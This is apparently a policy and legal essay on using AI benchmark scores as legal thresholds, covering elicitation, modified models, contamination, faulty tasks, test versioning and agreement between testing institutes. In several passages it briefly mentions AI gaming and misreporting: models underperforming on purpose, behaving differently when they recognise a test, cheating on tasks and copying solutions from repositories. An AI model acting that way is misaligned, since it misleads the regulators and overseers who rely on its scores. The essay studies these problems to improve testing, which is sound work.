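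To test a model with the best known elicitation, testers look for the prompts, tools, scaffold and budget that bring out its full ability. The provider is in the best position to do this, and an authority needs similar access to check the result. Neither can prove that it has found the best setup. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and describe the result as a lower bound. Judging a model by the best known elicitation makes the provider answerable for what other people could get out of it, and the measured ability can rise after release without any change to the weights.

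The deployed agent is the easiest of the four to define, because its setup already exists. Its builder can test it and controls its tools and instructions, so the builder is the natural party to hold responsible. But one model may be running inside thousands of agents that the model's provider never sees. Agents can also change in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives two examples, an agent that builds up a memory across sessions and one that discovers new ways to use its tools. The agents that matter most for safety may also belong to attackers, who will not report their capability test scores.

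Whether the law judges a model or an agent should depend on the duty. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft should depend on what a thief could do with them, so the model should be tested with the best elicitation methods known. A duty to supervise an agent at work should depend on what that agent can do with the tools it has.

### Models and systems under the AI Act

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act calls for a definition of general-purpose models that is "set apart from the notion of AI systems to enable legal certainty". A model's provider has duties under one part of the Act, and the provider of a system built on it has duties under others, mostly depending on the system's purpose. The rules for models still apply when a model is inside a system. If a company supplies a model in the EU and a customer builds an agent with it, the company remains the model's provider and the customer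 may be the agent's provider.

A customer can also become the provider of a model without changing it. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens when a supplier outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, but the customer sells a system containing the model there.

The separation makes it easier to tell who owes which duties, but some abilities can go untested. Suppose a provider tests a model in a simple scaffold with a million tokens per task, and the model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. A security company then adds a network scanner, memory and fifty times the token budget, and its agent solves 65%. The provider has never measured that agent. The security company did not train the model, so it does not become the model's provider. It may owe duties for its system, but those depend largely on the system's purpose and would not require it to work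 out whether the underlying model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

The higher score is still evidence about the model. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act recognizes that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after release or when deployers use it. The guidelines strongly advise a provider who disputes classification to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (how much text it can take in at once), so the Commission considers more than the bare model. But neither text specifies whose scaffold counts.

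Change also complicates the rules for systems. For high-risk systems, Article 3(23) treats a change after release as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to an agent that keeps finding new uses for its tools. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that a system can move into a higher risk category when someone puts it to a new use, and that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to identify.

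### When a modified model becomes a new one

According to Recital 97, developers can modify models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much modification this takes. In its guidelines, the Commission answers this question differently for the original provider and for other companies.

Any work the original provider does on a model after the large pre-training run, including after release, counts as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

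If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company can use up to 10²⁵ operations to train it further before meeting the criterion. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The threshold is relative to the computation used for the original model because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation.

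If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold for a systemic-risk model with a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the example, but only one knows or can estimate the original total. Oddly, only the company without that information becomes a provider, because the other company's threshold is higher.

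Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's capabilities. A company might use far less than a third of the original computation and still make the model much better at hacking. The guidelines call the criterion only indicative, which leaves room to assess capabilities directly, but they do not provide a test for doing so.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose one. Their external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre would compare the model's behaviour before and after modification. Testers would estimate its level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the changes:

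d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's level in a domain and m is the modified model's. If d exceeds a threshold, the model may count as new. The authors prefer a sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

A sum favours broad changes over narrow ones. If one modification raises all four levels by 0.5, d is 2. If another raises a single level by 1.5, d is 1.5. With a threshold of 1.75, only the first produces a new model, although the second causes the larger change in a single ability. A specialised hacking skill might barely change the scores in four broad domains. The authors acknowledge that their preferred method suits broad changes, and discuss an alternative that compares the two models' answers question by question. It can detect narrower changes but depends heavily on which questions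 the testers choose. They do not address when a modification should move a model into or out of the systemic-risk class.

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a change to the model, even when it is meant to teach the model to use tools. In their view, better prompts, scaffolds and access to tools may improve the model's performance but do not directly modify it. They also treat a chatbot's stored facts about a user as a change in the model's input. They leave regulators to decide how much to consider these parts of the surrounding system. Under either their approach or the Commission's, a scaffold that added 25 points to a hacking score would not by itself create a new model.

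### When better techniques arrive after release

Testing with the best known elicitation protects the public from underestimates. Attackers can use good scaffolds too, and a company allowed to choose its own setup has a reason to choose a poor one. The Californian developer whose model scored 52 and 48 could probably get below its threshold of 50 more reliably by using a weaker scaffold than by hoping for a low score on a given run. Hobbhahn and colleagues also consider how to stop companies from underperforming on purpose.

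Thorough elicitation costs more. Five attempts at each of the institute's 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, that would cost up to about $89,000. A frontier company could pay this easily, but a small company that modifies an open model might not.

The objection from legal certainty is more serious. A provider might test its model as well as anyone could, find it well below the threshold, and release it. Eighteen months later, somebody else's scaffold could raise the same model's score above the threshold. The provider could not have known this at release, and if the model is open, it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

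The EU's comparison with the most advanced models reduces the problem, because a better scaffold will often improve those models too. It will not improve all models equally, so an older model's relative position can still change. A fixed score in a Californian company's framework does not reduce the problem unless the framework limits the test to a named setup.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is classified when it meets the legal condition, and this is not limited to the time of release. But the guidelines also say that, until a delegated act adds benchmarks or changes the thresholds, only the computation threshold and the criterion for modified models can trigger the duty to notify. A scaffold added later could therefore subject the provider of a model that meets neither to the duties for systemic-risk models, without the provider knowing it or having to notify anyone.

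A rule could avoid this by counting only the techniques available on the date of the test. The provider would then know whether the duties applied, but the test would miss abilities that people discovered later. Designation by the Commission handles those abilities better, because the duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

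## Whether a test stays valid once a law names it

Even if a rule names the model, the scaffold and the budget, the test can stop measuring what legislators chose it to measure. Nearly every new model may pass it, its answers may end up in training data, or testers may discover that some of its tasks never worked. All three problems affected leading benchmarks in 2026, in one case within months of an expert recommendation.

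### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a best score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. That was bolder than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September 2026.

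That is a gain of about six points a month, so the best score would have risen by about 18 points during the three months normally allowed for objections to a delegated act.

The legal effect of rising scores depends on the kind of threshold. If a duty began at 50% on FrontierMath, the test would still place most models on the correct side, but the duty would apply to almost every new frontier model, which may be more than the legislator intended. A comparative definition, such as Article 3(64) of the AI Act, is harder to apply as scores rise than a fixed threshold. When the leaders all score around 94%, a model at 92% may be their equal or well behind them, because the last few points depend heavily on luck and on any faulty problems in the set.

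Saturation also makes results more sensitive to how analysts process them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR did not have to rerun any model. Such a correction could have lowered a model's horizon from ten hours to eight, removing it from a category that began at nine.

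Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but the hardest ones are often difficult to grade. METR's November update includes a task in which models design new evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. Newsroom America reported that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Such a task is closer to real research than an automatically checked programming exercise, but its score depends on people's opinions.

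### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its tasks or answers get into a model's training data. The coding test SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its 500 tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use to train models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or the wording of the task in some cases. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

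A model's ability to recall an answer when questioned does not prove that memory raised its score. Better evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One had a hidden check for a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the software release that had introduced the setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the whole test, about four times the typical run-to-run standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Some of those successes may have been good guesses. Averaging more runs would not remove the effect of memory, because the model has the same memory in every run.

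Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise the model's score above its real ability. That helps a developer who advertises the score, but under a capability trigger it can impose a duty on a developer whose model lacks the ability in question. Two equally able models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold because only one company had collected a particular website, possibly without either company knowing. The trigger gives developers a reason to remove test material from their training data, but also a reason to train a model to score lower. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

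OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the Commission in 2025 included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a regulator that adopted the basket would already have needed a replacement.

The replacement did not last either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the test after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test in July 2026.

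### Faulty tasks and new versions

OpenAI withdrew it mainly because of the quality of the tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review supervised by researchers classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a panel of software engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If a law relied on such a test, somebody would need the authority to decide which tasks were faulty.

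The faults push scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct work for not using a name that the instructions never mentioned, and others accept incomplete repairs. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those would be broken.

SWE-bench Verified had similar faults, even though three experts had reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For the 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of those tasks (59.4%). The flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. Without contamination, scores might therefore never have come close enough to the maximum for Hobbhahn and colleagues to retire the test.

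Repairing a test changes its scores too. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could easily cheat. The models' estimated horizons changed by very different amounts.

| Model | Old task set | Revised task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
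| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a duty had begun at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on the old task set and above it on the new one, although the model had not changed. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation, with a smaller contribution from new testing software. It accepts that the revision slightly changed what it was estimating, because it had added tasks without rigid selection criteria.

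The horizons also depend on assumptions about the human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's method is therefore much safer for describing a trend than for deciding whether one model has reached three hours.

### A repeatable score can still be wrong

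In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is consistency in scoring, from validity, which is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a program marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same wrong result.

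Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found faulty tasks in seven. On one of the ten, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban also cites a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities of concern under the EU AI Act. The study found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a provider could repeat those tests perfectly and learn nothing about the abilities that most worry regulators.

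For scoring that decides regulatory matters, Caban proposes that graders reach an agreement of at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This would be a useful check on human graders and AI judges, but it would not catch the "Paris" program, because there is no second grader to compare it with. For automatic scoring, experts would have to inspect a sample of passes and failures.

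When Sediqin and colleagues inspected 84 recorded passes on professional tasks, they accepted only 19. They required that the benchmark's own grader reproduce the pass, that the agent work out its answer in a traceable way, that its final report contain no serious false claim, and that the result hold over repeated runs. This standard is demanding, and an unstable pass can still be evidence of ability. But a regulator who sees only the pass rate cannot tell which passes were earned.

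Validity is also harder to establish in a dispute. A court can check whether a laboratory followed its instructions, but experts may reasonably disagree about whether a coding test measures "high-impact capabilities". Similarly, in Caban's own survey, the author and three language models agreed well (0.834) on which statistic each of 55 papers had reported, but much less (0.549) on whether the paper had used it properly.

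### Freezing the test or letting it change

Laws often rely on tests that somebody else has written. A law can name an outside document and give it legal force, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The law can refer to one dated edition or to whichever edition is current.

With a dated reference, a developer knows exactly which test counts. Under the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, a document incorporated into a US federal regulation has legal force only in the edition the office approved, and later revisions have no effect until the agency amends the regulation. The disadvantage is that a regulation naming the 2024 edition of SWE-bench Verified would still require that edition today.

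The EU has already had a dispute of this kind over cigarettes. Its Tobacco Products Directive limits tar and nicotine, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Dutch health campaigners objected that the smoking machines used in these tests leave open tiny filter holes that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so smokers inhale more than the machines record. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the directive did require the ISO methods. It added that standards not published in the Official Journal could not bind the public, though they could bind manufacturers with access to them. An AI model provider could likewise rely on a mandatory test that most experts had stopped trusting.

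A reference to the current edition avoids that problem but gives power to whoever maintains the test. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its competitors test their models on the same tasks. If a statute attached duties to "the current version", one developer could change its rivals' obligations by replacing some tasks.

Courts restrict how far public authorities can delegate rule-making to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court rejected a law that let a majority of coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a scheme in which a private company helped to calculate telecommunications charges, because the company was subordinate to the federal agency. Many state courts are wary of statutes that adopt a private body's future standards, and some interpret them as adopting only the edition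 that existed when the legislature acted. In the EU, the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 prevents institutions from giving wide discretion to outside bodies. A private laboratory can therefore write and maintain a test, but a public authority should adopt each version that changes legal duties.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission do that by delegated act. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. A delegated act naming a dated test version would be public and open to challenge in court. If it named "the latest version", it would raise the *Meroni* problem again.

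Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider what limits to place on the authority that makes updates. They regard updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because any fixed threshold will eventually include harmless models or miss dangerous ones. They also acknowledge three objections: updates can surprise companies, an agency may extend its own powers, and it may lack the expertise. Their remedies include:

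- a purpose clause, for example one confining updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named harm;
- reviews on a predictable timetable, with set procedures;
- a list of the data and criteria that the updater has to consider;
- notice and a chance to comment;
- an updater with enough staff and access to experts.

These limits would work well against a deliberate expansion of the law, but less well against a technical revision like METR's, which kept the test's purpose and still raised GPT-5's result from 138 minutes to 214. Whoever updates the test should also have to publish which models would change status under a new version before adopting it.

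The law could then let a technical body replace a leaked or faulty task with one of equal difficulty. A change to the threshold, the skills covered or the overall difficulty would need a delegated act or its equivalent elsewhere. This only works if somebody can show that the old and new versions are equally hard.

### How examinations link their versions

Examination boards have long faced this problem because they cannot reuse the same questions every year. A common solution is to include some of the same questions in both versions of the exam.

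Suppose one group of candidates averages 60% on an old exam, and 50% on 20 of its questions. A second group takes a new exam that contains the same 20 questions, and averages 55% on those and 58% overall. The second group did five points better on the shared questions, so it would probably have averaged about 65% on the old exam. It averaged only 58% on the new one, so the new exam must be about seven points harder. A pass mark of 70% on the old exam therefore becomes 63% on the new one.

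This simple version assumes that a point on the shared questions is worth a point on the whole exam. Item-response theory replaces that assumption with an estimate of each question's difficulty. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Because the shared questions have the same b in both exams, they put all the other questions on a single scale. Fithian applied item-response theory to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, so the method is practicable for AI.

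AI testers also have an advantage over examiners of people, because the same stored model can take both versions of a test in full without getting tired or learning from the first. A regulator could therefore link versions directly, provided it still had the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It left out some because the public could no longer use them, and others because they were too far behind or needed a very different scaffold. Losing access to old models is a particular problem for Hobbhahn and colleagues' plan, in which a reference model's score sets the threshold. If the developer withdrew that model, nobody could score it on a new version of the test, so the regulator would need a right to keep a working copy.

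Contamination is the main reason shared tasks work less well for AI. In the example, suppose the second group consists of newer models that scored five points higher only because they had seen the shared tasks. The two groups would then be equally able, the new exam would be only two points harder, and the correct threshold would be 68%. A regulator who used 63% would mistakenly impose duties on models that scored between 63% and 68%. Shared tasks need to stay secret, but testers use them for longer than any other tasks.

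A single conversion may not suit every model. Among the five newer models in METR's table, the revision raised horizons by between 7% and 55%. A regulator converting an old two-hour threshold would get about 128 minutes using the smallest change and 186 minutes using the largest. Some of that spread is random error. Exam boards can reduce such error by averaging over thousands of candidates, but there are only a few dozen frontier models, and many are closely related. Linking can reduce the disruption from a new test version, but a model near the threshold may still change sides.

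### What an official test protocol must fix

The official test protocol is where a regulator would turn these lessons into instructions. It needs to settle at least ten matters.

| Matter | What the protocol should state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact weights or dated release, with its settings | A provider can update a model without changing its name |
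| Scaffold | The software version, tools and instructions, or the method for choosing them | A provider can choose a scaffold that suits its model badly |
| Budget | Tokens and time for each attempt | A small budget can hide an ability |
| Number of runs | The number, chosen in advance, and how to combine the results | A tester can stop after a convenient score |
| Failed runs | Which failures to exclude, on what evidence, and who repeats them | A crash can count as inability, or an inconvenient result as a crash |
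| Scoring | The grader, the statistical code and the treatment of cheating | METR's correction lowered some results by up to 20% |
| Test version | A dated edition and a list of withdrawn tasks | A revision can move an unchanged model across the threshold |
| Date | The day that determines which version and techniques apply | A provider can choose between an old test and a new one |
| Secret and public tasks | Who holds the secret tasks, and when they become public | Answers reach the training data, or nobody can find the faults |
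| Notice | The warning before a change, and the position of models already tested | A duty begins overnight |

Failed runs need careful treatment. Sediqin and colleagues count an agent never using a tool as a sign of a technical fault, along with spent credit and broken test environments. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, an agent may also use no tools because the model refuses the task. Excluding those runs as technical faults would therefore be an important decision about what the test measures.

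Even an organised test such as METR's requires much judgement. METR's staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and correct spurious failures. They then run it on a separate test set, which keeps them from tuning the scaffold to the tasks used for the score. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough, and reviewers decide whether to rescore runs that look like cheating. If the law depended on the outcome, the criteria for those later decisions would have to be set before anyone saw the score. Ideally, the reviewers would not know which decision would move the model across the threshold.

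Secret tasks protect against contamination only while they stay secret. Frontier models usually run on their developers' own servers, so testing a model can reveal the tasks to its developer, which has the most to gain from seeing them. For open models, METR looks for a hosting company that will keep no data from its private tasks. An official tester could require a developer to keep no data either, or could run the model on the tester's own computers.

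Keeping the tasks completely secret would hide mistakes, since OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in both coding tests by examining the tasks alongside models' attempts. A reasonable compromise is to publish practice tasks of the same type and difficulty, keep the scored tasks secret while they are in use, and release them afterwards. A provider could then prepare for the test and later check whether a faulty task had affected its result.

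Long notice of a change helps companies plan, but it also keeps a bad test in force. The protocol could therefore require several months' notice for a new threshold or a new skill, and allow immediate replacement of a leaked task. Models that have already taken the test need a transitional rule, which could let them keep their status when the version changes unless the authority reviews them individually. That would have spared GPT-5's developer a new duty in the three-hour example. It would also let an older model avoid a duty that an equally capable new one has to meet, so the authority would need to review older models where the danger was serious.

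## Whether two testing bodies would reach the same result

Two testing bodies may report different scores for the same model even if they follow a protocol that fixes the test version, the scaffold and the number of runs. They use their own computers and software, and they fill any gaps in the instructions differently. If the model scores close to a threshold, whether its developer owes a duty can then depend on who tested it.

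### Two kinds of agreement

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the agreement between results that one laboratory gets when the same person uses the same method and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results that different laboratories get when they use the same method on identical samples. The standard treats each result as a sum:

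result = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is one laboratory's lasting deviation from that average, and e is the chance error in a single run. If s_L is the standard deviation of B and s_r is the standard deviation of e, then

repeatability variance = s_r²

reproducibility variance = s_L² + s_r²

Agreement between laboratories is harder to achieve because both kinds of error affect it. A laboratory also cannot find its own B by repeating the test, since B is the same every time.

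Suppose a coding test has an s_r of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found, and an s_L of 3 points. Two runs in the same laboratory will differ by less than 4.2 points (2.8 × 1.5) 95% of the time. For two runs in different laboratories, the same 95% limit is 9.4 points. If each laboratory averages ten runs, that limit falls only to 8.5 points.

A developer allowed to choose its own tester could exploit differences between laboratories. If a model's average over all laboratories is two points above the threshold, a single run in one laboratory will fall below the threshold about 28% of the time. A developer that commissions three laboratories and reports the lowest score will report one below the threshold about 62% of the time.

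### What governments found when they tested the same model

An international network of government AI institutes has run several joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
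|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before correction | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples in mathematics and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared code and transcripts, they traced the gap in their results to how their software extracted the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore could not have found the fault just by repeating its original test.

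The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because one of them had made a mistake that the others could correct. The UK institute gave basic instructions, Singapore added four examples, and the US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The gap of 9.4 points was more than twenty times the error that the UK and US institutes reported for their own scores.

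Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise in February 2025 on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the third exercise, which covered agents.

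In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and people at the participating institutes graded the records. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In doubtful cases, some human graders chose pass or fail while others declined to judge, and two people could read the same record and disagree about whether the agent had done harm.

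In the part on hacking, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia agreed on a temperature, a token limit, a set of tools and ten attempts per task. They then varied one setting at a time on two models, and most changes had no significant effect. When the testers removed a tool, for example, the agents usually found another way to do the task, such as running Python from the command line. This is encouraging for a detailed protocol, but the institutes shared much of their code, so the exercise could not show what happens when testers write their own.

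### Twelve scenarios, two separate systems

In 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes tested whether they would reach the same result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports their tests of three models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, of which each institute designed half. The institutes used the same tasks, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own agent software and tools. They ran every task ten times with every model. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all data safely.

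| Tasks and model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points. The sixth differs by 23 points, which would happen by chance in about one comparison in a hundred. If a duty began at 50%, it would apply to Model B in Singapore but not in Korea.

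The scoring rule magnified this gap. Model B met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's, a difference of less than six points. But a run counted as a success only if the agent met every criterion, so missing one was enough to fail the run. A legal test that uses all-or-nothing scoring will be more sensitive to small differences between laboratories than one that gives partial credit.

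The treatment of unfinished runs also affected the results. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs on Korea's tasks because they reached a limit, while Korea, which set its limit differently, excluded none. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, Model B's 36.4% would have been 33.3%, closer to Korea's 31.7%.

The institutes used different methods, so this was not strictly a test of reproducibility under ISO 5725. But it resembles what would happen if a law specified the tasks and the pass mark and left the rest to the testers. Although the tasks measured careful data handling rather than dangerous ability, a hacking test would depend on the same kinds of software.

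### When a developer and an outside tester disagree

Developers' scores tend to match outsiders' scores on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI compared developers' reported results on GPQA with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. Scores on agent tests are less likely to match, mainly because testers may use different scaffolds (the software that runs the model as an agent). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

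Published scores for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly match on one benchmark and differ on another. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April 2026 and got 90% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. NVIDIA's catalogue lists 90.1% and 80.6%, presumably DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI says that its coding scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token budget. If a duty applied to models scoring at least 77% on SWE-bench Verified, it would cover DeepSeek V4 Pro under the catalogue's score but not under CAISI's.

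CAISI and DeepSeek also disagreed about how close the model was to the leading models, which matters for a comparative rule such as Article 3(64) of the AI Act. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, which reduces the concern that a US agency might have its own reasons to rank a Chinese model low.

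In an earlier disagreement, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath in 2025, well below OpenAI's highest claim, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. Both organizations could therefore have reported their results honestly, and a law would have to specify which score counts.

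Even one agency's results for the same model can change. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 and did not explain the change. If the second score has a similar error, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so it could be due to chance or a difference in setup.

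### Biological tests that do not share a scale

Outsiders often cannot tell whether two companies' test results on biological weapons disagree. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

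The baseline alone can change the result. Suppose novices complete 30% of a laboratory procedure with a new model's help, 28% with an older model's and 20% with only a search engine. From the same data, one company could report that its model adds 10 percentage points over the search engine, and another could report that it adds 2 over the older model.

GovAI recommends that providers report this added help in a standard format. That would let the EU's regulators see which baseline a company used, though they would still have to decide which one the law requires. A common format also wouldn't remove differences in method, such as how long the novices work and how much training they get.

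### How other fields check their laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water, food or building materials commonly follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires impartiality, competent staff, suitable equipment, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty and records that would let someone repeat the work. An accreditation body inspects each laboratory and accredits it for particular tests or types of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure pesticides. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, while the United States has several. These bodies review one another, which helps a regulator in one country trust a laboratory in another.

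An inspection can confirm that a laboratory follows good procedures, but not that it gets the right answer. Accredited laboratories therefore also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all portions of the same material and compares their results. A common way to score each laboratory is

z = (x − X) / s

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and s is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong.

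The 2024 mathematics exercise worked much like a proficiency test. With an accepted value of 96% and a standard deviation (s) of 1.5 points, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of −4.1 and its corrected result a z-score of 0.1.

Three laboratories are enough to reveal a large mistake, but too few to estimate how much laboratories in general disagree. With three results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the calculated figure. With ten, the range narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times. The international network has ten members, so it could produce a useful estimate if most of them test the same model.

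### What would serve as the common sample

Unlike a water sample, a file of model weights does not decay, and every copy is identical. But the results can depend on whose computers run the model. Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, because some companies cut answers short or returned errors that counted as wrong answers. CAISI avoided outside hosts when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran a compressed version, which it believed the developer supplied to customers, and first checked that it could reproduce the developer's scores on two tests.

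Closed models are harder to share. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions. A laboratory with ordinary access would test a different version, and a low score might mean only that the safeguards had worked.

An organiser could send out different things, depending on which part of the work it wanted to check.

| What each laboratory receives | What the comparison checks | What it misses |
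|---|---|---|
| Records of an agent's attempts | Grading | Errors in running the agent |
| A complete agent with its tasks | Running and grading | Skill in elicitation |
| A model without a scaffold | Elicitation as well | The cause of any disagreement |

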